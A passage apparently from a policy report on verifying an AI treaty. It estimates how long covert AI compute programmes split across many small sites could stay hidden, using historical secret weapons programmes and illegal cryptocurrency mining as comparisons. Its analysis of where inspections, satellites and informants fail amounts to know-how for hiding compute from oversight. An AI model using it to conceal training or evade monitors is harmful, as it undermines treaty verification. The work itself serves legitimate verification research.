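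Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general in charge of military industry, fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. Five days later, Iraq invited the IAEA to Baghdad. On 17 August Iraq admitted that it had planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel, and on 20 August it handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents from a farm, where it said Kamel had hidden them. The IAEA did not meet Kamel until 22 August, but his defection had already forced these disclosures because the government had to assume that he would talk.

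The papers from the farm also showed that Iraq's intelligence service had helped with purchases. United Nations (1997) records that Iraqi officials first denied this but, after seeing copies of their own documents, said that the service's front company had placed about 30 contracts, of which seven had gone through.

Kamel's defection is a good example of a common cause, because it exposed secrets from several sites at once. But he fled more than four years after the war, when sanctions and inspections had already weakened the government, so his case does not show how often a senior planner would defect from a programme that was going well.

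### Where the likeness to computing fails

Iraq's programme shows that a large workforce does not make early exposure certain, but Iraq had advantages that few evaders would share. Its police could torture or kill anyone they suspected of disloyalty and punish the person's family, which must have kept the leak rate low. A company in a democracy has no such power, and even another dictatorship might have staff who travel more or can easily contact people abroad. The war also cut the programme short, so nobody knows whether Iraq would have built a bomb before its secret came out.

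Iraq's nuclear programme had about nine main sites, whereas Rahman's scenarios for covert computing need between 34 and 2,880. Iraq's plants were also stages in a chain, so discovering one could point to the next. For example, a plant that makes uranium compounds implies another that uses them. Computing sites would all do the same work, so their linkage probability is probably lower.

Specialised equipment made Iraq's guilt easier to prove. Hundreds of tonnes of magnets have no innocent commercial use, so photographs of a few lorries were enough to start a diplomatic crisis. Two AI servers in a rented room, by contrast, have many innocent uses. Inspectors could do something similar to the workshop visits of 1991 by comparing the number of chips a country has declared with the number its suppliers could have delivered. To detect hidden stocks as small as Rahman's, however, these estimates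 would have to be far more accurate than today's.

Uranium also leaves traces that computing does not. Inspectors swabbed equipment and nearby surfaces, and later tested Iraq's rivers with instruments sensitive enough to detect the country's legitimate use of medical isotopes. To hide what Al Jesira had made, Iraq moved 2,500 cubic metres of liquid waste containing uranium to a petrol storage tank about 30 kilometres away. A computing site gives off heat and uses electricity, but both stop when the machines are removed, so its owner would have little left to clean up.

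An AI programme could also finish sooner. Iraq took about eight years from choosing electromagnetic separation to installing its first production machines, whereas Rahman's training runs last no more than about two years. Iraq's closest parallel to such a short project is the plant for extracting uranium from reactor fuel, which engineers designed and assembled inside an existing building in little more than three months. The outside world heard about it almost five years later.

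Inspecting Iraq took a great deal of work even with so few main sites. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) counts 573 inspections by 34 teams, which took 5,057 inspector-days, or almost nine per inspection. At that rate, visiting 625 sites once would take about 5,500 inspector-days. Inspecting a room with two server racks should take much less time than inspecting a uranium plant, but inspectors would first have to find the 625 rooms.

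By October 1997 the IAEA had made more than 1,000 monitoring visits, most of them without notice. It still could not rule out undiscovered duplicate plants, though it thought them unlikely, and American searches after the 2003 invasion found none. It also warned that it could not guarantee that its monitoring would detect small groups of centrifuges or weapons research done on computers.

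## Other secret programmes with few sites and with many

Iraq kept nine main nuclear sites hidden for about nine years, but we can't tell from one case whether fewer sites would have stayed secret for longer. Among the programmes in the table, those with more sites mostly stayed secret longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Rahman's argument.

The years run from the start of the programme or, for a single plant, from the start of construction. Many of the figures are rough, and governments often learned of a programme earlier than they have admitted.

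| Programme | Main sites | Staff | Years hidden from foreign governments | Years hidden from the public | First known cause of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | 1 | Unknown | About 6 | 6 to 7 | Photographs copied from an official's computer |
| Iran, Natanz | 1 | Unknown | 2 at most | About 2 | Disputed; an exile group announced it |
| Iran, Fordow | 1 | Unknown | Less than 3 | About 3 | Western intelligence, method secret |
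| Iran, Minzadehei | 1 | Unknown | Under 1, or up to 4 | Same | Israel followed scientists there |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | About 4 | Up to 300 on weapons work | 3 | 3 until suspicion, 19 until confirmation | Satellite images of a test site |
| Iraq, nuclear weapons | 9 | Up to 7,000 scientists and technicians | 9 | 9 | A defecting engineer |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | About 20 | Over 30,000 | 15 | 18 | A defecting institute director |
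| United States, Manhattan Project | More than 30 | About 125,000 at the peak | 0 from the Soviet Union | 3 | Soviet agents |
| China, missile silos | 3 fields, 320 silos | Unknown | Unknown | About 1 | A television video, then satellite images |

The single plants stayed secret for about six years at most, Iraq's programme for nine and Biopreparat for 15. The Manhattan Project and China's silos, which had more sites than any of the others, don't fit this pattern of multi-site programmes staying secret longer.

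### Biopreparat and its two defectors

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. By the late 1980s, Biopreparat had about 20 main institutes and plants (some counts reach 40) and more than 30,000 employees.

Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a defence ministry plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant was not part of Biopreparat, but it belonged to the same weapons effort. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, so the outbreak did not settle whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

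Two senior insiders exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described almost the whole organisation. No public account describes a comparable disclosure by any of the tens of thousands of ordinary employees. The number of senior people who could travel abroad may therefore have mattered more than the total number of staff. The number of sites still had some effect, because each additional institute needed a director, but an unstaffed room of AI chips does not need one.

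Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership privately, without telling the public. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where the hosts had already removed equipment and then evaded questions. The experts left convinced that the programme existed, but with little proof to show others. The public got confirmation only in 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted to the programme.

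### The Manhattan Project was secret from some people only

The American project to build an atomic bomb employed about 125,000 people in mid-1944. Most of them did not know what they were making, and the public found out only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. As far as historians know, Germany and Japan never learned how far the work had got.

The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project from the start. Its agents in Britain were reporting on bomb research in 1941, before the US Army took charge of the American effort in 1942. At least five people inside the project later passed on information: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval. Compartmentation did little to stop Fuchs and Hall, because they were physicists who needed to understand the bomb to work on it. Closing half of the project's sites would probably not have stopped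 them either.

The project also shows that much careless talk does not expose a secret. From September 1943 the Army investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. If the workforce averaged 75,000 over three years, there was one case for every 150 person-years and one known agent, of five in total, for every 45,000. The cases were thus about 300 times as common as known agents, yet Germany and Japan don't seem to have learned anything useful from them. Surveys of how often employees gossip would therefore badly overstate the risk of exposure.

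### One reactor in Syria, and a small programme in South Africa

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with North Korean help. From outside it looked like a plain square building, and American analysts had seen it in satellite images without recognising it. In early 2007, Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer, which revealed that the building was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, and the United States published its evidence the following April.

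Using only one site may have helped Syria keep Al Kibar secret for six years, but it did not prevent its discovery. The official's computer would have posed the same risk of exposure if Syria had split the same equipment between two buildings.

South Africa's programme is the best example of sensors revealing a secret programme first. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed this, the story soon reached the press, and South Africa abandoned the site. But it kept working on the bomb, and from 1981 it assembled its weapons in an ordinary-looking building near Pretoria. The programme employed about 100 people then and 300 by 1989. The outside world got no confirmation until March 1993, when President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six bombs and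 dismantled them.

Satellites revealed South Africa's intentions within about three years, while the assembly building seems to have stayed secret for 12. Test shafts in a desert have few innocent explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by Allison and Herzog (2025), says that a weapon can be assembled in small laboratories or dispersed facilities, while making the nuclear material needs large plants or produces detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. Training AI at small sites is more like assembling a weapon, and making the chips is more like enriching uranium.

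### Iran before 2025

Iran is a particularly useful case because it built several secret sites while mostly the same foreign intelligence agencies were watching. In August 2002, an exile opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant at a press conference in Washington. The group may have had its own sources in Iran, or a foreign intelligence service may have given it the information to publish.

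Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, became public in September 2009. Iran told the IAEA about it only days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. Western officials said their agencies had been following the site for years, so the public date is a poor measure of how long it was hidden from them.

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took a large archive on Iran's pre-2003 work on a nuclear bomb. Foreign governments already knew the work had taken place, but the archive gave them names, places and designs. Iran had kept the records of many sites in one building, so a single break-in could expose them together.

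### What the strikes showed about Iran's dispersed sites

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it seemed to know a great deal about the sites and the people. ProPublica interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, who credited agents on the ground with much of the information behind the air strikes. Missiles hit the bedrooms of nuclear scientists. Euronews (2025) carried a similar account, also based on ten officials, and warned that some of their claims had been impossible to verify. Ynet's *‘Israeli spies in Iran for years’*, which summarises reporting by The Times, says Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran's work went well beyond the main sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

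These officials had a strong incentive to make Israeli intelligence look all-knowing, and a site it had missed would not appear in their accounts. But Ynet's *Operation Narnia* reports that by spring 2025, before the war, Israel's analysts were no longer confident they would notice in time if Iran's leader secretly approved a bomb.

Inspectors can know that an enrichment plant exists without knowing exactly where it is. Iran declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to the agency's November 2026 report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among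 the targets.

Intelligence agencies may know more about Iran's nuclear programme than the IAEA does. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and can't verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). But the United States also seems to want to know more, as it is offering up to $20 million for information, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026). Israel had already offered money and safety to informants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Such offers may also be meant to make Iranian officials distrust one another, so they are only weak evidence that foreign governments lack information.

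### Following scientists to a new site

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. On 3 March Israel bombed Minzadehei, an underground site on the edge of Tehran where it said scientists were secretly developing a key component for nuclear weapons. The military said that Iran had moved the work there after the 2025 war and that Israel found the site by monitoring the scientists (The Times of Israel, *IDF says it destroyed secret underground site where Iran moved nuclear project*). AFP's *Israel army says struck 'covert underground' nuclear site in Iran* (2026) quotes the same claim.

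The evidence for this comes almost entirely from Israel. The Jerusalem Post acknowledged doubts about the site's importance and answered them by citing more Israeli sources. The site's age is also uncertain. i24NEWS's *Satellite images show renewed activity at the Iranian nuclear weapons site* (2026) mentions an account on X that dates the infrastructure to 2022. If that is right, the site already existed during the 2025 war, and Israel either did not know about it or chose not to mention it.

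If the military's explanation is true, Iran staffed its new site with people whom Israel was already watching. A hidden computing programme with many sites could be exposed in the same way, because a technician who looks after 25 addresses could lead a patient observer to all of them. But the observer would first need a reason to follow that technician, whereas Israel had had reason to follow Iran's nuclear scientists for decades.

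Satellite images have revealed Iranian construction more readily than its purpose. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that the IAEA could see movement there but did not know what was happening inside. The most specific claim about the interior came from Israeli intelligence, which believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026).

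The newest example is a site near Behjatabad, between Natanz and Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that visible building work began in December 2025 and that a Washington think tank described the site publicly in November 2026, when it had at least four active tunnel entrances. The public learned of Iran's digging less than a year after visible work began, but outsiders still don't know what the site is for. The think tank could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while another analyst thought it might be a missile base.

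### Inspectors who looked where they were told

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked and what that implies for AI. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrate on the facilities that a country declares, and they have worked very well there. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting any diversion of the most sensitive material, and Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards.

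The same system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while under these agreements. Inspectors also missed nuclear weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. They did better in North Korea, where their first visits showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

The gap was partly deliberate. Baker lists several explanations that experts have offered. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and they thought few countries could build a complete nuclear supply chain alone. They also believed governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and they knew of no good method for finding hidden plants.

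After Iraq's programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit places a country has not declared. It has had no known major failure, but Baker describes it as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the protocol, and inspectors did detect undeclared nuclear activities there. The IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious places, and Baker considers those tips irreplaceable.

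An AI treaty could easily repeat the first version of this system. Inspectors might monitor every registered cluster almost perfectly and never visit a room with 16 chips. Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI verification, given enough preparation, but is considering training on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, with verification tools built into the chips. That optimism does not necessarily apply to hundreds of undeclared rooms, especially if their chips are older and lack such tools.

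### Why more sites seem to mean longer secrecy

The pattern in the table could arise even if the number of sites had no effect. Suppose that every programme starts with one site, adds another each year and has a 10% chance of exposure each year, however large it is. A programme exposed after two years will have about two sites, and one exposed after 15 years about 15. The programmes with the most sites will therefore be those that kept their secret longest, but only because a programme must stay secret for a long time to grow large. Biopreparat, for example, could not have built 20 institutes in secret if Pasechnik had defected in 1975.

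The table leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. A state that builds a bomb usually wants its rivals to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid, as happened in South Africa. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government can benefit from a secretly trained model without revealing how it was trained. The public record of hidden AI programmes may therefore be even less complete.

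Searchers also concentrate on large programmes and on countries they already distrust. If investigators found two of ten small programmes and eight of ten large ones, the difference could mean that large programmes leak more, or only that investigators spent four times the effort on them. Iran's sites in the table were exposed quickly partly because Israel has spent decades looking for them, while nobody appears to have searched South African industrial estates as hard.

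Statistics also cannot separate the effects of sites, staff and time, because all three tend to rise together and the table has only nine rows. Al Kibar and Natanz make a slightly cleaner comparison. Both were single nuclear plants that Middle Eastern governments built in the early 2000s, and Israel had strong reasons to look for both. Al Kibar stayed hidden from foreign governments for about six years and Natanz for two at most. If programmes with the same number of sites can differ threefold in how long they stay hidden, the number of sites is probably not the main influence.

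Expert opinion has the same problems. Allison and Herzog modelled the race between hiding nuclear weapons work and detecting it, starting detection at 50 points and evasion at 20 to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead. They make clear that the scores are illustrative, but a consensus based on known cases cannot account for secrets that are still intact. They also describe late Cold War monitoring as relatively robust until the discovery of Iraq's programme exposed its limits. In 1990, an inspector who had found no violations could not have known whether a country had no programme or had hidden one well.

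### People came first more often than sensors

People were the earliest known source in five of the nine cases. In three of these (the Manhattan Project, Biopreparat and Iraq), an insider chose to talk. Those three programmes also had the largest known workforces of the nine. In the other two, Al Kibar and Minzadehei, foreign agents exploited people who had not meant to reveal anything. Sensors were the earliest known source for South Africa and China, and the original source is uncertain in the remaining two cases.

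The figure of five out of seven comes from a small sample, and governments have reasons to hide how they learned something. An official may credit a satellite to protect an informant, or credit an informant for what a satellite found in order to frighten a rival's scientists.

Sensors can expose a secret programme before insiders do if its sites share a visible feature, as China's missile silos did. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, describes how a colleague used a short clip from Chinese state television to locate a training area where inflatable domes covered new missile silos. The domes protected the silos from the weather and hid them from satellites, but analysts could now look for the domes. Within a month they had found three more fields with room for 320 silos, without any insider choosing to talk. Small computing sites would be much harder to find this way unless their owner fitted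 them all with the same unusual equipment outside.

### A rough rate per person

Three of the cases allow a crude estimate of how often insiders reveal a programme to a foreign government. The average staff figures are all guesses, including the 3,000 used earlier for Iraq.

| Programme | Person-years | Known disclosures by insiders | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, until 1989 | 15,000 × 15 = 225,000 | 1 | 4 |
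| Manhattan Project | 75,000 × 3 = 225,000 | 5 | 22 |
| Iraq, until 1991 | 3,000 × 9 = 27,000 | 1 | 37 |

The South African programme adds almost no evidence about this rate. It employed an average of 150 people over 15 years, which gives 2,250 person-years with no known disclosure by an insider. At the 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any rate from zero to 1,300 disclosures per million person-years.

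The rates count everyone on the payroll. If only one employee in ten understood the purpose of the work, the rate among those who did would be about 40 to 370 per million. Grimes's range of 4 to 245 is similar, but this is weak support because both estimates rely on exposed programmes, which biases them upward. Leaving out spies who were never caught lowers the rates, as does drawing two of the three cases from police states.

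For a programme with 1,000 person-years of work, the payroll rates imply a 0.4% to 4% chance that an insider exposes it. If everyone involved understands the purpose, the chance is 4% to 31%. The second range suits a small computing programme better, since its few technicians would handle the chips themselves. That range excludes exposure by satellite, through stolen files or by following employees, so the total risk must be higher.

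The same cases don't give a rate of discovery per site. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, foreign governments learned what most of the sites were for only after insiders had revealed the programme, so there are hardly any independent discoveries to count.

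## What illegal cryptocurrency mining shows about small hidden computing sites

Authorities in Malaysia and Iran have found thousands of small illegal cryptocurrency mining sites and published totals, so these sites provide better evidence of how often outsiders find a hidden site than secret weapons programmes do. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by using specialised computers to solve mathematical puzzles before other miners do. Like AI servers, these machines run day and night, use a lot of electricity, give off heat and need people to install and repair them.

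According to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*, Iran's state grid company, Tavanir, says the mining machines it has seized would use 800 megawatts, or about 3.3 kilowatts each. A 16-kilowatt AI site at the registration threshold therefore draws about as much power as five of these machines.

### China after the 2021 ban

China had 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021, according to Cambridge figures quoted by the news site ForkLog. The government banned mining that June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracks mining after the ban, and the data company Hashrate Index provides the later estimates.

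| Period | China's estimated share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.8% | Hashrate Index |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

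The figure of zero for mining in China after the ban is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge's figures come from mining pools, services through which miners combine their computing power, and a miner can hide a machine's location from the pool. Cambridge doubts that miners could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in China in one month. It thinks many Chinese miners carried on after the ban and at first made their machines appear to be abroad. About a fifth of world mining is therefore the best estimate of what continued in China.

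The later figures come from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and two 2026 editions. They combine pool data with machine sales and software use, so they are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share higher, at 15–20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

Cambridge says Chinese mining survived partly because miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Lax enforcement may have mattered as much. Reuters reports that some local governments had built more data centres than they could use, which left spare power and computing capacity for miners.

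In December 2025, about 400,000 mining machines in Xinjiang, in China's far west, went offline during a crackdown. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) estimates that China's mining output fell by 14%, from 145 to 125 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at a puzzle). Even after the fall, estimated output was 14% higher than a year earlier.

Little is publicly known about how Chinese authorities find these sites or whether finding one leads them to others. Two months before the crackdown, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) could not confirm rumours of earlier raids in Xinjiang. As with smuggled AI chips, sales records showed that mining machines were in use but not where. Canaan, which makes the machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

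An analyst looking for a hidden AI programme would know even less than one looking for illegal miners. Miners must connect to a public network to earn anything, so outsiders can estimate their total output without finding any sites, but AI sites need to exchange data only with one another.

### Malaysia's stolen electricity

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for electricity and pays the taxes. Police look for sites that steal power, often by connecting to the supply ahead of the meter. Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reports that the authorities found 13,827 such premises between 2020 and August 2025. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion) to them.

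Officials use drones to look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, while police carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Neighbours also help find the machines. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes residents complaining of strange bird noises, which were recordings that miners played to cover the sound of the machines. In the state of Perlis, public reports of power disruptions led police to seven premises, according to The Sun Daily's *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment* (2026).

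The utility's losses give a rough idea of how long a site ran before someone found it. The 13,827 premises cost it an average of about RM330,000 each. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that police took 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. At 3.3 kilowatts each, 25 machines use about 720,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If we assume that electricity was worth half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average site had run for about 11 months.

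If sites run until someone finds them, an average life of 11 months means a discovery rate of about one per site per year. The true rate is probably lower, because the average leaves out sites that nobody found. Individual cases vary widely. Police said that one group in Johor had been operating for about a month, while the same arithmetic applied to the losses in Perlis gives about four years.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many sites the Malaysian authorities miss, but the network data allow a crude one. In the edition for the third quarter of 2026, Philpot puts Malaysian mining at about 6 exahashes (6 million trillion guesses) per second. The machines that went offline in Xinjiang each made about 50 trillion guesses per second, if they accounted for the whole fall in China's output. At that speed, Malaysia would have 120,000 machines running, or 4,800 sites if each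 held 25 machines. The authorities found about 2,400 premises a year, which suggests a discovery rate of 0.5 per site per year. A year's search would then miss about two-thirds of the sites. This estimate could be too high or too low, since the 6 exahashes include legal mines and may leave out some hidden ones.

These rates, 0.5 and 1 per year, apply to sites that steal electricity. Theft can overload local lines, and it gives the utility a financial reason to look for the sites. A covert AI programme that pays for its electricity would avoid both problems, so its sites should be harder to find.

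### Iran's raids and rewards

Iran licenses some miners, but most operate without a licence so that they can use subsidised electricity. By 2021, the state power company Tavanir had found 5,380 unauthorised farms and seized 216,758 machines, according to Forkast. Fortune (2021) reports that the government used spies to find computers hidden in places including homes and mosques.

Tavanir also pays informants. Particle.news' *Iran Escalates Raids and Bounties on Illegal Bitcoin Mines as Grid Strains* reports a reward of one million toman, about $24, for a tip that leads to illegal equipment. That may be enough to get a neighbour who has heard fans through a wall to report them, but it is weak evidence of what a well-paid technician would do for a large reward. No figures show how many sites the tips have uncovered.

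Estimates of how many illegal mining machines Iran has missed differ widely. In March 2025 a Tavanir official estimated that about 700,000 were still running, according to Iran International. The head of Tehran's electricity distributor later put the country's total at 427,000 machines, 95% of them illegal, according to CoinGeek. Iran has seized 240,000 machines, so these estimates imply that it has missed between 63% and 74%. These percentages are rough because the seizures took place over several years and smugglers keep bringing in more machines.

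The higher estimate is doubtful. Before the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, Iran produced about 9 exahashes per second, by Philpot's figures. If 700,000 machines produced that, each would be only about a quarter as fast as those in Xinjiang. Iran's machines may be very old, or the network data may miss many of them. Iranian officials also have a reason to exaggerate, because they blame illegal miners for power shortages.

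Seizures in Iran seem to have slowed sharply after 2021. If Tavanir's two totals count from the same date, the company seized only about 23,000 more machines over the next three years or more. That would be at most 2% of running machines a year, compared with 50% or more in Malaysia. Differences in enforcement effort probably explain more of this gap than hiding methods do, since bne IntelliNews notes that Iran's police often have more pressing work. Damage to the power supply reduced mining much more than the raids did. Philpot estimates that Iran's mining output fell to about 2 exahashes per second after the strikes and stayed there.

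The published accounts don't describe the discovery of one Iranian farm leading police to others. Particle.news reports that some miners move quickly after a raid, so police would have to follow any lead to other farms at once.

### Small sites and large ones

The table gives the size of the sites that police found. The last column assumes 3.3 kilowatts per machine.

| Raids | Sites | Machines | Machines per site | Power per site |
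|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manjung, Malaysia | 9 | 61 | 7 | 23 kW |
| Tehran Province | 104 | 1,465 | 14 | 47 kW |
| Johor, Malaysia, July 2026 | 4 | 71 | 18 | 59 kW |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids | 75,578 | 25 | 83 kW |
| Perlis, Malaysia, January 2026 | 7 | 259 | 37 | 120 kW |
| Iran, up to 2021 | 5,380 | 216,758 | 40 | 130 kW |
| Abandoned factory, Tehran, 2021 | 1 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 23 MW |

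Police can find computing sites that satellites would miss. The Sun Malaysia's *Police seize 61 bitcoin machines in Manjung electricity theft crackdown* describes how police raided nine bitcoin mining sites at once, after reports of electricity theft and checks by the utility's engineers. The sites were close in size to a 16-kilowatt AI site.

It is less clear whether larger sites are easier to find, because nobody knows how many of each size remain hidden. One large discovery can uncover more machines than several smaller ones. Forkast's *Iran seizes record haul of 7,000 crypto mining machines* reports that police found 7,000 machines in the factory and about 3,000 others in Tehran over two days. If the factory's machines were all running, they drew more than twice the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably identify data centres. Large sites aren't always removed quickly, however.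 Miners moved into a largely empty Malaysian shopping mall in early 2022 and had left by early 2025, after a TikTok video of them went viral, though their operation may have been legal.

### Independent owners and a single programme

Malaysia's raids have not ended illegal mining. Police in one town, Seri Iskandar, seized 62 machines at two operations in July 2026 (The Star, *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft*, 2026) and 48 more in November (Astro Awani, *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*).

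Illegal cryptocurrency mining survives partly because its sites have separate owners. A miner who is caught and cooperates fully still can't reveal the addresses of competitors he has never met. Sites in a hidden AI programme share technicians, software, suppliers and planners, so finding one should be more likely to lead investigators to others.

The Johor case resembles a covert AI computing programme split across many sites, but on a very small scale. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that a manager and two technicians ran all four sites, and that police arrested them over two days. Police may have followed the men from one site to another, or found the sites separately. They can't know whether the group had a fifth site.

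Police made 629 arrests in 3,049 raids, so at least four raids in five probably led to no arrest. A raid on an unstaffed AI site would likewise leave investigators with equipment and paperwork but nobody to question. Paperwork can still connect sites. *TNB loses RM4.57b to illegal crypto mining premises* reports that the Malaysian utility keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. The Johor group rented through a third party, so an intermediary who arranges several leases may be a better lead than any one tenant.

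Not all mining sites are independent, either. The operators move so readily from place to place that Malaysia's deputy energy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, thinks organised criminals run many of the sites. If so, some groups may have survived losing several sites. But the totals are for premises and machines, not groups, so we can't tell from them how often a single discovery leads to the shutdown of a whole network.

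Mining also continues partly because it is profitable. Police valued the equipment seized in Perlis at about RM3,700 per machine. The Johor group earned between RM1,100 and RM1,400 per machine in a month, without paying for electricity. At those rates, a machine earns back its value in about three months, so a site that lasts 11 months is profitable even if police then take everything. The industry can survive a high discovery rate because new sites are cheap, at about $22,000 for 25 machines, whereas the chips for one AI site of 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

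### Hiding from one's own government

Illegal cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia and Iran hide from the authorities that run the grid and can search buildings. A company breaking an AI limit in its own country would be in a similar position, although it would probably pay for its electricity.

A government running a secret AI programme would be hiding from other governments, so it could order its utility to ignore a suspicious load and tell local police not to follow up complaints. Foreign agencies could not openly fly heat-sensing drones over its shopping streets or send inspectors to check its meters. Malaysia's discovery rates are therefore probably far higher than a state programme would face.

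In Venezuela, a ban on mining coexists with mining by the state. The government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet estimated mining output rose by 20% between March and June. Philpot quotes a specialist who says the state runs most of the country's mining, while the authorities pursue private miners who use the residential grid.

Some local sources of information remain even under state control. Residents who notice noise or power cuts can still complain online, where foreign investigators can read their posts. Whoever made the viral video from the Malaysian mall did not need access to the utility's records.

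## Whether insiders talk, and what one discovered site proves

A covert AI programme may not steal electricity as illegal miners do, so investigators would depend more on insiders. Rahman has made two claims about insiders that seem hard to reconcile.

In MIRI's April 2026 announcement, Rahman argued that an evader could never guarantee that none of its technicians would report the network. In the full paper a month later, Rahman rated the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private evaders but low against states, the widest such gap of any measure the paper recommends.

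Both statements can be true, because an evader can't be sure that everyone will stay silent even if the chance of a report is only 1%. But an analyst who relied only on the April version would probably overestimate the danger to a government programme.

### Why a state's workers are less likely to report

A worker who reports a company for breaking domestic law may lose their job and face a lawsuit, but the law is on the worker's side and the regulator is easy to reach. When a state runs the covert programme, it also controls the police, and a worker who talks to foreigners risks prison or worse. Fear of such punishment probably helped keep Iraq's nuclear staff quiet.

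Workers also differ in whether they think the project is wrong. The draft treaty relies partly on people inside a secret programme fearing superintelligence themselves. Some would, but planners can avoid hiring them, and a government can tell its staff that a rival is cheating too. A government technician may then see reporting as treason, whereas a company technician is more likely to see it as a public duty.

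Rahman stresses that whistleblower programmes are limited by jurisdiction, since one state's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet institute director, could defect because his job took him to France. A technician who looks after computer rooms in provincial towns has no such reason to travel, and may not know of any safe way to contact a foreign government from home.

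### Making it safer to report

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would not apply to protected reports. The treaty's technical body would run confidential channels that also accept anonymous reports. Member states would offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families.

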